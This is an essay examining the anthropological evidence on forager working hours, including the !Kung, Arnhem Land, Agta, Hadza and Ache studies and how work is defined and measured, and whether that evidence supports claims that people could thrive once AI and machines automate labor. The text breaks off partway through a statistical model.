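# What forager time-use evidence suggests about human wellbeing after labor automation

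## The affluent-forager thesis and why it is applied to automation

Foragers, or hunter-gatherers, live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. Everyone lived this way until farming began about ten thousand years ago. Lee and Daly write in *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers* that foragers still occupied a third of the globe in AD 1500, including all of Australia and most of North America. Since the 1960s, some anthropologists have argued that foragers worked few hours and lived well. The best-known version of this argument is Marshall Sahlins's affluent-forager thesis, which holds that foragers satisfied their wants with little work because their wants were modest. Writers on automation now cite the thesis as a sign that people could thrive without jobs if machines did the work.

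### The view before the 1960s

Most anthropologists in the mid-twentieth century believed that foragers had to work constantly to survive. *The Original Affluent Society*, the opening chapter of Sahlins's 1972 book *Stone Age Economics*, collects examples of this belief. Melville Herskovits wrote in 1958 that food in Aboriginal Australia was so scant that only "the most intense application" made survival possible. Robert Lowie thought hunters had to work much harder than farmers and herders, and the archaeologist Robert Braidwood credited agriculture with making leisure generally available for the first time. A lack of free time also seemed to explain why foragers had so few possessions and such simple technology.

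Europeans misjudged foragers partly because of where and when they met them. Farmers, colonial empires and later states had violently pushed most foragers out of their homelands, as The Nation's *Do We Need to Work?* recounts, yet explorers took the survivors for living fossils. Explorers also misread what they saw. Charles Sturt saw Aboriginal Australians gathering mimosa gum and concluded that hunger had driven them to it. George Grey, who led expeditions in Australia in the 1830s, answered that the gum was a favorite food, and that when it was in season, people could camp together in larger numbers than at other times.

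### The 1966 conference and Sahlins's argument

The reversal dates from a symposium that Richard Lee and Irven DeVore organized at the University of Chicago on April 6–9, 1966. They published the proceedings as *Man the hunter* (1968). Lee had lived among the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa (called Bushmen in older books), and had recorded how much they worked and ate. His fieldwork, according to *The Politics of Egalitarianism*, showed that foraging gave people a secure living, and Sahlins drew on it for the idea he first presented at the symposium and later refined for his book.

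Sahlins defined an affluent society as one in which people easily satisfy all their material wants, either by producing much or by desiring little. He named the first way after the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. It assumes that wants are great, perhaps infinite, and that industry narrows the gap between wants and means. He called the second way, which he attributed to foragers, the "Zen road". It assumes that wants are finite and few, and that tools hardly change but are good enough. Because affluence in this sense is a relation between wants and means, people who own next to nothing can qualify, and Sahlins conceded that foragers' standard of living was objectively low. The definition also leaves out a good deal, including child mortality, so a society could meet it even if many of its children died.

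Sahlins gave a practical explanation for why foragers want so little. A camp soon runs low on food within easy reach, so its members must move, and because they carry what they own on their backs, a second copy of a tool is a burden. The materials for a new one (wood, reeds, bone, grass) are free for the taking, and nearly every adult knows how to work them. Storing food would tie the camp to a place where food was running out, and neighbors would regard the store as hoarding. Sahlins argued that foragers had never made an institution of acquisitive impulses, and he denied that they were holding such impulses in check. He took much of this from Lorna Marshall, who wrote that the !Kung enjoyed "a kind of material plenty", but she made an exception of food and water, of which she thought they had barely enough.

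In his famous estimate, Sahlins wrote that reports on living foragers suggest a mean of three to five hours of food production per adult worker per day, or 21 to 35 hours a week. He relied chiefly on two short studies, one by Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur in Arnhem Land in northern Australia and one by Lee among the !Kung. He added explorers' estimates and a rough guess by the anthropologist James Woodburn for the Hadza of East Africa. The foragers worked for a day or two, then took a day or two off, when they slept a great deal during the day. Contrary to the older view, Sahlins argued that work per person increases and leisure decreases as culture evolves.

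Estimates of forager work hours depend on which activities they include. Food-getting time is the hours people spend hunting, gathering and fishing. Total work adds food preparation, tool-making, fetching water and firewood, other chores and, in some studies, childcare. Sahlins's range mixes the two. The Arnhem Land hours include preparing food and repairing weapons, while Lee's, as Sahlins noted, leave out cooking and making implements. It is also unclear which measure should be compared with a modern working week, because office workers also cook and clean after hours.

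Two further parts of the chapter are seldom cited with the number. First, Sahlins argued that mobile bands had to limit their numbers as well as their goods, and he listed infanticide, the killing of the old and sexual abstinence during nursing among the practices that did so. He called the resulting pattern of small, scattered groups "the cost of living well". Second, he doubted his own evidence. He wrote that treating present-day desert foragers as a picture of the Stone Age was a liberty, and that colonial contact might have destroyed rituals and exchanges that once filled people's time. He knew of a troubling case in eastern Arnhem Land, where an elaborate cycle of ceremonial exchange was still running and Donald Thomson had found everyone but the youngest children busy. Food was no harder to get there than elsewhere, but people were working for prestige. If other foragers had once lived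 like that, some of the leisure that visitors later observed may have been the idleness of people who had lost much of what they used to do.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted similarly short working hours for the future. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a slump, he forecast that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He reasoned that capital growing at 2 percent a year would multiply more than sevenfold in that time, and that technical efficiency was rising too. Barring major wars and major population growth, he expected that humanity would by then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or have the solution in sight. He regarded unemployment caused by machines as a temporary maladjustment.

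Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative ones, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbors. He thought the relative kind might be insatiable, but his forecast depended only on meeting the absolute kind, after which he expected people to prefer spending their energy on something other than economic gain.

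Keynes thought that people would need some work to be contented for ages to come, so he proposed sharing out whatever work remained as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts. Three hours a day was "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us". Popular retellings tend to blur the difference between this proposal and a calculation that production would require fifteen hours a week from each person. Keynes intended the fifteen hours partly to help people cope with no longer needing to work. He believed that nature had evolved human beings, with all their deepest instincts, to solve the economic problem, and he looked on the readjustment "with dread", expecting something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was the rich of his own day, most of whom, he thought, had failed disastrously at living without duties or ties.

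### Why writers on automation join the two

Lee's estimate for the !Kung was also about fifteen hours a week. The match with Keynes's figure is a coincidence, though it makes the two easy to link. Lee was estimating how long it took to get the food a camp needed to survive, whereas Keynes was proposing a ration of work for people who might not cope without it.

The better reason for connecting Sahlins with Keynes is that Sahlins contradicts one of Keynes's premises. Keynes assumed that the struggle for subsistence had always been humanity's most pressing problem. If so, people have never lived without it, and instincts shaped by it may serve them badly once it ends. Sahlins held that the "economic problem" is easily solvable with Stone Age techniques. If he was right, people had already solved it for most of the human past, and they did not break down. The anthropologist James Suzman draws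 this conclusion in the New Statesman's *Automation may bring the realisation that we're not hard-wired to work* (2018).

The psychologist Peter Gray made nearly the whole argument in one essay, *Economists are Obsessed with "Job Creation." How about Less Work?* (2017). He wrote that foragers spent about 20 hours a week hunting and gathering and a few more on other tasks, did it for fun among friends, and put no pressure on anyone who preferred to stay in camp. He argued that evolution has had little time to change people since, and that now that machines can do the farming and manufacturing, people "can regain the freedom" foragers had, provided that society finds a way to distribute goods other than through wages. Gray acknowledged that unemployed people are often depressed, but he blamed this on a culture that treats having no job as failure. The example of foragers cannot establish that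 cause, because foragers never experienced unemployment in a society where most people have jobs.

The pairing is awkward in a way that neither writer dwells on. Keynes was describing the first of Sahlins's two roads, producing much, and so far that road has not led to leisure. *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (Stella, 2026) puts American output per person in 2024 at 7.8 times its 1930 level, near the top of Keynes's range. Yet hours worked in American business per head of population were 10 percent higher in 2024 than in 1973. Stella's explanation is that most of the gain never reached ordinary paychecks, and Gray's is similar. Another possibility is that wants grew along with output. If so, the forager example is less reassuring, because foragers' leisure depended on their wants not growing.

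AI has made the question more urgent. Labor automation means machines doing work that people used to do for pay, and full automation means that production no longer needs human labor at all. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded the company Mechanize, consider full automation inevitable. They expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become far richer through investments, property and government transfers. As precedents, they cite the decline of child labor and the citizens of Qatar, who live well on the labor of migrants. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, cites the courtiers of eighteenth-century Europe, who had every material resource and didn't need a wage. Their memoirs describe days spent on gossip, rank and intrigue. Similar evidence frightened Keynes. Foragers feature in the debate partly because they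 are a more cheerful precedent. They also differed from courtiers in having no riches and little rank, so the choice between the two comparisons depends on which of these features automation would reproduce.

### The inference, step by step

Gray comes closest to stating the argument in full. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. Foragers worked little.
2. Foragers were well.
3. Their wellbeing did not depend on jobs.
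4. So people whose labor machines have replaced could be well too.

The first step is a matter of measurement. Its truth may depend on whether "work" means time spent getting food or total work, and it also depends on which foragers are measured. Woodburn distinguished immediate-return societies, whose members eat food soon after getting it and keep few stores or lasting assets, from delayed-return societies, whose members store food or put work into things that bring returns later, such as large boats and fish traps. The thesis is mostly about immediate-return societies, of which the Hadza and the !Kung are the standard examples.

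The third step matters only if it means that foragers' wellbeing owed nothing to the things a job gives a wage worker, such as a reason to get up, company, or the knowledge that other people rely on what one does. If it means only that foragers had no employers or wages, it is trivially true. Foragers worked short hours, but they fed their families and neighbors by that work. They are evidence about life with little necessary work, whereas full automation would leave none. A shorter working week is a much closer match, and some economists would rather discuss that. Alex Tabarrok, whom Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed for *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong*, points out that a fall in work need not mean unemployment and could mean shorter weeks, longer retirements or more holidays.

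The argument also depends on how the "could" in the conclusion is read. The weak reading is that human nature does not rule out a good life without a full-time job. A single well-documented forager people might be enough to show that, and Suzman's claim that people are not "hard-wired" to work as they now do is similarly modest. Gray needs the strong reading, that people in an automated economy would in fact be well, or would be once distribution was solved. For that, the automated economy would have to resemble a forager camp in whatever made the camp a good place to live, and short hours may not have been the main reason.

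### Hours, satisfaction and preferences

Claims that foragers "lived well" mix three different quantities, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Hours spent on each activity are the easiest to measure. A time allocation study systematically records what members of a community do through the day. It can show that people spent four hours getting food and three asleep in the shade, but not whether they liked it.

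Researchers usually measure wellbeing by asking people to rate their satisfaction with life as a whole, commonly on a scale from 0 to 10. Sahlins had no such ratings and inferred contentment from behavior instead. He noted that foragers strolled between camps and ate all their food at once, and he cited the Jesuit Paul Le Jeune, who traveled with the Montagnais of eastern Canada in the seventeenth century and reported that they kept laughing when there was little to eat. These accounts are useful, but they come from outsiders, and cheerfulness in a famine may be a way of getting through it. The Montagnais told Le Jeune that he would fall sick if he let himself be sad.

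Preferences concern what people would choose if they knew the alternatives and could have them. Sahlins had some evidence of these, since the Hadza lived among farmers and declined to farm, mainly on the grounds that it was too much hard work. But Marshall, in the same passage that praised the material plenty of the !Kung, expected them to want European goods as soon as they saw more of Europeans. If she was right, their modest wants were at least partly an adaptive preference, one that people hold because better options are unavailable or unknown. A satisfied person can have adaptive preferences, or can still want a job. High ratings of life in a forager camp, or in a country living on the output of machines, would therefore not show whether the people there would have chosen that life.

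## The first counts of forager working hours

Sahlins's estimate of three to five hours a day came mostly from three camps, two in Arnhem Land and one in the Kalahari. Together the camps held fewer than forty adults on an average day, and the longest record covers four weeks. The researchers were open about these limits. They also counted different activities as work, and much of the later disagreement over how hard foragers worked is about which activities to include.

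### Arnhem Land, 1948

Margaret McArthur, a nutritionist, and Frederick McCarthy, a museum curator, were the first to measure the work of Australian foragers. McArthur had joined the American-Australian Scientific Expedition to Arnhem Land, which was set up partly to learn how well people could live off the land there. She and McCarthy camped with two small groups and recorded what each adult did through the day. They published the findings in 1960. According to Altman (2011), in *From Kunnanj, Fish Creek, to Mumeka, Mann River*, Australian anthropologists largely ignored the findings until Sahlins took them up.

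McArthur and McCarthy recorded how six men and three women at the inland camp, Fish Creek, spent their time for 14 days in October, at the end of the dry season. At Hemple Bay, on the coast of Groote Eylandt, they followed four men and four women, who had five children with them, for seven days in May. Kaplan (2000), in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, gives shorter periods, 11 days for Fish Creek and 4 for Hemple Bay, but those are the days on which McArthur recorded what people ate.

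Kaplan puts daily work at Fish Creek at 3 hours 44 minutes for men and 3 hours 50 minutes for women, and at Hemple Bay at 5 hours 9 minutes for men and 5 hours 7 minutes for women. Altman reports the men's and women's figures the other way round in both camps, but this hardly matters because they differ by only six minutes at Fish Creek and two at Hemple Bay. Over a seven-day week, this comes to about 27 hours at Fish Creek and 36 at Hemple Bay. The figures include food preparation and weapon repair, and rest days are counted in the averages. The Fish Creek women fished or gathered every day, but the men hunted only about every second day, so a day's hunting must have been much longer than the average suggests.

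Fish Creek was closer to an experiment than to ordinary life. Kaplan, following the anthropologist Nurit Bird-David, writes that the researchers picked up the nine adults at a mission station and persuaded them to take part. Flour, rice and sugar from the missions were by then a normal part of people's diet, and the researchers asked the group to eat only wild food. The men's reaction is awkward for the thesis that foragers have modest wants. Within a week they were tired of the diet and several threatened to leave. On 12 October two of them walked to the mission at Oenpelli and came back with flour and rice. The researchers persuaded them not to eat it until the study was over.

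The nine adults at Fish Creek also had nobody else to feed, while the eight at Hemple Bay fed thirteen people, including themselves. The adults' work comes to about 3 hours 10 minutes a day per person fed at Hemple Bay and about 3 hours 45 minutes at Fish Creek. Feeding children could therefore explain the whole difference in adults' hours between the camps, as Sahlins suspected, although children eat less than adults and Hemple Bay had more plant food. In groups this small, one person's habits also affect the average. Wilira, one of the six men at Fish Creek, never went hunting with the others. He repaired their spears, made pipes, netted fish energetically on one day, and otherwise mostly talked, ate and slept.

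It is hard to say whether the hours are too low or too high. Metal tools made the work quicker, and with most people living at missions there was less competition for game. But plant food was scarce at Fish Creek that month, and Sahlins thought these part-time foragers were probably less skilled than their ancestors. McCarthy and McArthur claimed only that their figures held for the people they had watched, which seems safe.

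Altman made a longer check in the same region. In 1979 and 1980 he lived at Mumeka, an Aboriginal outstation about 100 kilometers away, and recorded people's time on 256 days spread over a full year. Adults worked 3.6 hours a day, of which they spent 2.6 getting food and most of the rest making art for sale. These hours resemble those at Fish Creek, but wild food supplied only 46 percent of people's energy at Mumeka. They bought the rest, which replaced the starchy foods that women once had to gather. If getting the remainder from the bush had taken the same effort per calorie, people would have spent over five and a half hours a day getting food, or about 40 a week. That is a crude extrapolation, but it agrees with Altman's conclusion that affluence, if measured by hours worked, is more likely to be recent in Arnhem Land than ancient.

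Altman also objects to comparing the Arnhem Land hours with a standard working week. Every adult in the two camps worked, whereas only about 60 percent of working-age Australians were in the workforce in 1947. If two in five of the Fish Creek adults had stayed at home, the others would have had to work 45 hours a week to keep the average at 27, and at Hemple Bay they would have needed nearly 60. The correction is a good one for paid work, but it goes too far here because the Arnhem Land hours include cooking, and the Australians whom the census left out of the workforce included housewives, who also cooked.

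### Dobe, 1964

Richard Lee started counting working hours because he distrusted his first impression that food was easy to gather. On his first full day at Dobe, a waterhole in what is now Botswana, his !Kung neighbors (who call themselves Ju/'hoansi) asked for a lift to a grove of mongongo trees, whose nuts are their most important plant food. Lee (2013) reports in *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi* that each woman picked about 23,000 calories of nuts in two hours, enough to feed one person for ten days.

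The outing shows why working hours are hard to count. Lee's truck had saved the party about six hours of walking. The nuts then had to be cracked, which he later estimated took about an hour per person per day. The same harvest could be recorded as two hours' work, as eight if walking is included, or as roughly eighteen if cracking is included too.

Lee kept his work diary from July 6 to August 2, 1964. He checked the whole camp at sunrise and sunset to find out what each person was doing that day, counted the visitors who had to be fed, noted which hunters came home with meat, and weighed samples of what the women carried back. Kaplan adds that Lee recorded when people left camp and returned. The camp's population ranged from 23 to 40, with about 20 adults on an average day.

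Over four weeks, those adults spent only 199 of a possible 562 days getting food. Lee gives the average as 2.4 days a week, ranging from 1.9 in the lightest week to 3.2 in the heaviest. Men went out 2.7 days a week and women 2.1. Seven men hunted for a total of 78 man-days and made only 18 kills. As at Fish Creek, much depended on one person. Toma, who had excellent dogs, killed four warthogs that supplied two-thirds of the meat.

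The low number of working days is the best-supported part of Lee's result. Lee's count covered one camp in one month, which might have been unusual, but in 1969 Patricia Draper studied seven foraging camps about 70 miles to the south and found an average of 2.3 working days a week, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5.

The season is a bigger concern, because conditions were getting harder as Lee counted, though he thought July was neither the best nor the worst time of year. In June the gatherers had walked 9 to 14 kilometers to the nut groves and back, and by August they were walking 19. The last week of the diary also had the most work. Lee kept no work diary during three lean months late in the dry season, when, according to his dissertation, which Kaplan quotes, !Kung life "approaches the precarious conditions" that people used to associate with foraging. He argued that the rest of the year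 could not have been much worse, because people's body weights were fairly stable. There is a separate, bitter dispute about how hungry the !Kung were.

### Why the !Kung week has several lengths

Writers variously put the !Kung working week at 15, 17, 20, or 12 to 19 hours, but all of these figures come from the same 28-day diary. The diary mainly records how many days people worked, so anyone calculating hours has to decide how long a day's work lasted.

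Sahlins multiplied two and a half days by six hours to get 15 hours a week. Lee himself gave the range of "twelve to nineteen hours" in 1968. A critical reviewer of James Suzman's book *Work* in The New Republic presumes that Lee used a range to show imprecision. The range seems more likely to reflect the difference between a light week and a heavy one, since 1.9 and 3.2 six-hour days come to about 11 and 19 hours.

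Lee later raised the estimate to "about 20 hours" for 2.4 days, which implies a working day of a little over eight hours. His detailed table lists 21.6 hours for men and 12.6 for women, which average 17.1. Those figures exactly equal 2.7 eight-hour days and 2.1 six-hour days. Elsewhere in the same chapter he writes that people had to work 20 to 30 hours a week for their subsistence. The difference between 15 and 20 hours therefore comes from assumptions about the length of a day out, not from new observations of the !Kung. People may have spent much of that day walking or sitting under a tree.

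According to The New Republic, Suzman writes, citing only Lee, that foragers like the Ju/'hoansi "rarely" worked more than 15 hours a week, and that this was probably the norm for most of the history of *Homo sapiens*. But 15 hours, the lowest figure, is an average, so people worked longer in some weeks. In the heaviest week of the diary, the adults worked about 19 hours even if a day's work lasted only six.

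### Adding the chores

These figures cover only time spent getting food. Lee warns that it would be misleading to stop there, and he adds two other kinds of work. Making and repairing tools, clothes and huts took men about an hour a day and women about 45 minutes. Housework (preparing food, butchering, fetching water and firewood, washing utensils and cleaning the living space) took men over two hours a day and women over three.

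| Hours per week, as Lee estimates them | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting food | 21.6 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Making and fixing tools | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Housework | 15.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |

The fuller count more than doubles the working week and changes the comparison between the sexes. Measured by food-getting alone, women appear to work little more than half as long as men. But housework makes up over half of women's total, so most of the work that the narrow definition left out was women's.

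Lee defends the 42-hour figure by pointing out that wage workers have chores too, though economists leave cooking and cleaning out of the working week. He cites research showing that North American wage earners, particularly those with many children, spend up to 40 hours a week on housework, shopping and washing on top of their jobs. He is right to count this time. Food-getting time should be compared with paid work, and total work with paid work plus chores. The New Republic instead compares Lee's 42.3-hour total with an average of 35 hours for most paid work in the United States. But Lee's own comparison favors his argument, because "up to 40 hours" describes the busiest households and he sets it against a !Kung average. His evidence suggests that the !Kung probably worked less in total than people with full-time jobs, but it doesn't show how much less.

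Even the 42-hour total omits childcare, as the demographer Nancy Howell, who was married to Lee and worked with him at Dobe, pointed out. Polly Wiessner, another anthropologist who lived with the !Kung, thought that keeping up social relations was also work, since people depended on those ties in bad times. Kaplan quotes her estimate that counting those hours could turn a 14-hour week into a 40-hour one. He asks why lunch with a client should count as work if a long walk to see a relative in another camp does not. There may be no principled answer, particularly if foragers did not divide their days into work and leisure, but a forager total that includes visiting relatives should be compared with a modern total that includes it too.

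### The Alyawara and the Ache

In central Australia the choice of definition made an even larger difference. Hawkes and O'Connell (1981), in *Affluent hunters?*, estimated that Alyawara women living traditionally may have spent up to 70 hours a week collecting and processing enough food for themselves alone. According to Kaplan, the result surprised them. The Alyawara and the !Kung had similar habitats and technology, yet the !Kung figures were only a fifth to a half of the Alyawara ones. Hawkes and O'Connell traced the gap to food processing time, which they had counted and Lee had not.

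The figure of 70 hours a week is an upper bound inferred from data on plant collecting, so it doesn't mean that a typical Alyawara woman worked ten hours every day. Different definitions of work don't seem to explain the whole gap between the Alyawara and the !Kung. Even with housework and tool-making included, Lee's !Kung women reach only 40 hours. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference between living on mongongo nuts and living on whatever the Alyawara had to gather. *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers* (Kelly 2013) attributes the 70 hours to the Ache of Paraguay, apparently by mistake, since the 1981 paper is about the Alyawara.

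Kelly writes that some foragers forage for eight or more hours a day, and he refers to a 1985 study of Ache men by Kim Hill and colleagues. Foraging eight hours every day would take 56 hours a week before any cooking, which is well above Sahlins's range.

Data on the Ache also bear on Sahlins's explanation for short hours, that foragers stop when they have enough. If wants are fixed, a hunter who brings in food faster should stop sooner. The alternative is that people keep hunting as long as it benefits them more than anything else they could be doing. Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985), in *How much is enough?*, modeled this alternative by assuming that foragers allocate their time to leave more surviving descendants, and tested both ideas against data from the Ache and other groups. The model's predictions generally held, while those based on limited needs generally failed. They also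 objected that calling needs limited does not explain what sets them or why they differ from one people to another.

People might also forage for only a few hours for other reasons. The Hiwi of Venezuela go out for no more than two or three hours a day, and Kelly's explanation is that working longer in the heat might burn more energy than it brought in. In 1974, while Wiessner was with the !Kung, high winds destroyed most of the mongongo crop in her area. By August people had stopped working because, they said, there was nothing worth hunting or gathering, and they sat around chatting and mending tools. A time record from that month would have shown a lot of leisure.

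### What survives of the 15-to-20-hour week

The claim holds for getting food at Dobe in the winter of 1964. Adults went out two or three days a week, for about 15 to 20 hours in total, and Draper's camps followed much the same pattern. Kelly, a critic of the affluence thesis, accepts that many foragers spend little time foraging and that some go out only every other day or so. The old belief that foragers had to search for food from morning to night was wrong about the !Kung.

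By Lee's figures, the number covers less than half of the work a !Kung adult had to do, even without counting childcare. It also does not describe foragers in general. The adults at Hemple Bay, who are part of Sahlins's own evidence, spent 36 hours a week on food and weapons, and the Alyawara and Ache evidence suggests even longer hours.

The argument from foragers to automation begins with the claim that foragers worked little, which is therefore true only of some foragers and of one part of their work, the food quest. Suzman and Gray both rely on that part. It is the closest thing foragers had to a job, so comparing it with paid hours makes some sense, and someone defending a 15-hour working week can fairly cite Dobe. But even Dobe is not an example of life without necessary work. With tool-making and housework included, a !Kung adult averaged about six hours of necessary tasks a day, counting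 rest days.

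## Later measurements comparing foragers, farmers and wage workers

In his diary of the Dobe camp, Lee counted days of work rather than hours. Many later researchers estimated hours more directly, by recording what people were doing at sampled moments. Three large studies, all using this method at least in part, have since compared foragers with farmers or wage workers. In all three, adults averaged more than 15 hours of work a week, even by the narrowest definition. But the findings conflict on whether people lose leisure when they take up farming.

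### How spot checks work

In a spot check, an observer notes what a person is doing at a sampled moment. Hames and Paolisso, in *Behavioral Observation*, compare the result to a photograph, and continuous observation to a video. One photograph reveals little, but with enough of them, shares of sightings estimate shares of time:

*hours spent on an activity = (sightings of the activity ÷ all sightings) × hours in the sampled period*

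In their example, if 15 percent of sightings during a 14-hour waking day are of people preparing food, then people spend about 2.1 hours a day on it. Researchers choose their visiting times at random or space them evenly through the day, because an observer who always came at noon would miss the evening meal. They record what each person was doing when first seen, before the visit could interrupt it.

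Charles Erasmus and his wife made about 5,000 such observations among the Mayo of northwestern Mexico in 1948. According to Gross (1984), in *Time Allocation*, anthropologists largely ignored the technique until Allen Johnson presented a modern version in 1975. Johnson and his wife had worked among the Machiguenga, who garden and forage in the Peruvian lowlands. According to the United Nations University, they visited every household within 45 minutes' walk at randomly chosen daylight hours for ten months.

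Unlike a log of departures and returns such as Lee's, spot checks record cooking and childcare as easily as hunting. A log can show that a woman was away for seven hours and came back with nuts, but it omits most of what she did in camp, where much of the work takes place. Spot checks also let one or two observers cover a whole community for months.

The objections to diaries are narrower. People who don't write can't keep them, and people who do must remember what they did the day before and for how long. But Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) report in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* that the two methods have given similar numbers where researchers used both at once. This similarity matters for comparisons with industrial countries, where nearly all the data come from diaries.

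Spot checks are imprecise about individuals. If someone rests for a third of the day, an estimate from 30 sightings could easily fall anywhere between 17 and 50 percent. Averages over a hundred people are much more reliable. The method also works badly for people who are out of sight. Observers usually ask others in camp where an absent man has gone and check with him when he returns. They learn that he went fishing but not how long he sat on the bank, so they count any rest during the trip as fishing.

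An activity can be hard to classify even when the observer sees it clearly. Hames and Paolisso give the example of someone resting, hoe in hand, while others work in the garden. One observer might record this as rest and another as hoeing. When a mother nurses a baby while making a basket, the researcher needs a rule for which activity to record.

### Ten Agta camps

The Agta of the northern Philippines live in small camps and fish, gather and hunt. Some camps still live entirely by foraging, while others spend much of their time working on nearby farms. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) used this variation to compare foraging with farm work within a single people. Earlier comparisons were between peoples, who differ in many ways besides how they get food.

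The researchers recorded each camp member's activity four times a day, at three-hour intervals. They made 10,706 observations of 359 people, including 142 adults, in ten camps. Adults were at leisure (resting, socializing, playing or sleeping) for 34.7 percent of daylight. They spent 29.2 percent on work outside camp, 24.0 percent on domestic chores and 12.2 percent on direct childcare.

According to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, the sampled day ran from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., or 84 hours a week. The shares therefore come to about 29 hours of leisure, 25 of work outside camp, 20 of chores and 10 of childcare. Excluding childcare, Agta adults worked about 45 hours a week, close to the 42 that Lee estimated for the !Kung using a much cruder method.

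Men did more than twice as much of the work outside camp as women, women did more of the other work, and both had about the same amount of leisure. *Bargaining between the sexes* (Deb, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) found that couples also split leisure fairly evenly among the BaYaka, foragers in the Republic of Congo, with husbands having 55 percent of it on average. Among the Agta, people aged 10 to 18 spent 41 percent of daylight working outside camp, a larger share than adults did. Adults' leisure may therefore depend partly on young people's work, which a count of adult hours leaves out.

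To measure the effect of farm work, Dyble and colleagues calculated the share of each camp's outside work that was not foraging, which ranged from zero to 80 percent. The non-foraging work was mostly farm labor but included jobs such as collecting rattan cane to sell. They then fitted a straight line relating this share to leisure across the ten camps, and its slope was −0.185. On that line, a camp that did no foraging would spend 18.5 percentage points less of its daylight at leisure than one that only foraged, or about 15.5 fewer of the 84 daylight hours in a week.

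No camp had given up foraging altogether, so it is safer to stay within the observed range. The line predicts about 12 fewer hours of leisure a week in a camp at 80 percent non-foraging work than in a camp at zero. With only ten camps, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1 hour to 24. Work outside camp rose by about 11 hours over the same range, which is consistent with the university's summary that Agta who mainly farmed worked around 30 hours a week and foragers around 20.

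The loss of leisure was clear only among women. Their slope of −0.278 implies nearly 19 fewer hours of leisure a week in the camp with the least foraging than in one that only foraged. The men's slope of −0.090 implies six fewer hours, a difference that could be due to chance. A second analysis, which controlled for age and for having a child under two, found the same pattern. But the men's confidence interval includes the women's estimate, so the data do not establish that farm work has no effect on men's leisure.

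Dyble and colleagues suggest reasons why women might do more of the extra work. Hunting and fishing can take years to learn, whereas men and women may be able to replace each other more easily in a rice field. Men may also have had no more leisure to give up, because they already worked long hours outside camp. According to the university's announcement, farming drew women away from domestic activities, but the researchers found no clear change in time spent on chores. The time for the extra work seems to have come mostly from leisure.

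The camps did not take up farm work at random. Dyble and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to each camp's distance from farms and its members' interest in working there. Hunting and fishing may also have been poorer near farms, in which case some people there would have worked longer hours even without farm work.

### Foragers, gardeners and apes

Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) studied how humans get enough food to support large brains and many children. They gathered published figures on 14 forager societies and 22 societies of horticulturalists, small-scale farmers who work garden plots with hand tools. The foragers spent an average of 4.5 hours a day on subsistence (about 32 hours a week), and the horticulturalists spent 4.1 (about 29 hours a week). Kraft and colleagues concluded that farming does not necessarily mean longer hours.

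Average working time varied widely between societies, from 2.6 to 7.0 hours a day among foragers and from 1.8 to 8.5 among horticulturalists. This variation makes the comparison between the two groups imprecise. The published test result implies a margin of error of a little over an hour a day, so horticulturalists in general might work anywhere from five hours a week more than foragers to ten hours less. It is safer to conclude that how a society gets its food does not predict well how long its members work.

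Horticulturalists produced about 2,160 kilocalories an hour, compared with 730 for foragers, but they did not work noticeably less. Much of the extra food probably went to children. Women among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, have 9.1 children on average, compared with 6.2 among the Hadza foragers of Tanzania. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects machines to bring leisure, since tripling hourly output seems to have fed more people without shortening the workday.

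The 4.5-hour average leaves out tool-making, meals, and fetching water and firewood, because most of the older studies did not record them. Kraft and colleagues had much better data for the Hadza, with nearly 64,000 spot observations in 16 camps and 73 trips on which researchers followed people out of camp. With all these activities included, Hadza men worked about 50 hours a week and women about 40. Kraft and colleagues cite these figures against the claim that foragers worked 15 hours a week.

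The claim deserves the criticism, but the Hadza totals are poor evidence against it because they include time spent eating, which isn't counted in an office worker's week. The cross-cultural average is better evidence because it excludes meals and is still twice Sahlins's 15 hours a week for the !Kung. Even the forager society with the shortest workday, 2.6 hours, worked about 18 hours a week.

Kraft and colleagues included meals so that they could compare humans with other great apes. Apes eat as they forage, and they spend seven to eight hours a day feeding and moving between foods. Comparing that with the human average of 4.5 hours, which excludes meals, would be misleading. With meals included, Hadza women worked just under six hours a day and men about seven, hardly less than an ape. Human foraging is also more strenuous. Hadza men burned about 700 kilocalories a day on subsistence,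 compared with 150 to 300 for male apes. Humans gain time mainly by getting more food per hour, which also lets them take whole days off while others feed them.

### What changes when people work for money

Bhui and colleagues asked whether people whose work is more commercial also work longer. They used data from eight small-scale societies, where anthropologists had made 45,019 random spot checks on 863 adults between 1972 and 1987. Their definition of work covered producing and preparing food, housework, making things, childcare, acquiring information, and all commercial activity, including wage labor, growing crops for sale and shopping.

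For each person they estimated total weekly work and the share of it that was commercial. They then fitted this equation, separately for men and women:

$$w_{is} = \alpha_s + \beta_s c_{is} + \gamma_s X_{is} + \varepsilon_{is}$$

Here $w_{is}$ is the weekly hours of work of person $i$ in society $s$, $c_{is}$ is the commercial share of that work, from 0 to 1, and $X_{is}$ is the person's age relative to the average. The intercept $\alpha_s$ is the weekly hours of someone of average age who does no commercial work, and $\beta_s$ is the weekly hours of someone of the same age whose work is all commercial, minus $\alpha_s$. The term $\varepsilon_{is}$ covers everything else that makes one person work longer than another.

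Each society has its own coefficients, but the model assumes that all of them come from one common distribution:

$$(\alpha_s, \beta_s, \gamma_s) \sim \mathcal{N}\big((\alpha, \beta, \gamma), \Sigma\big)$$

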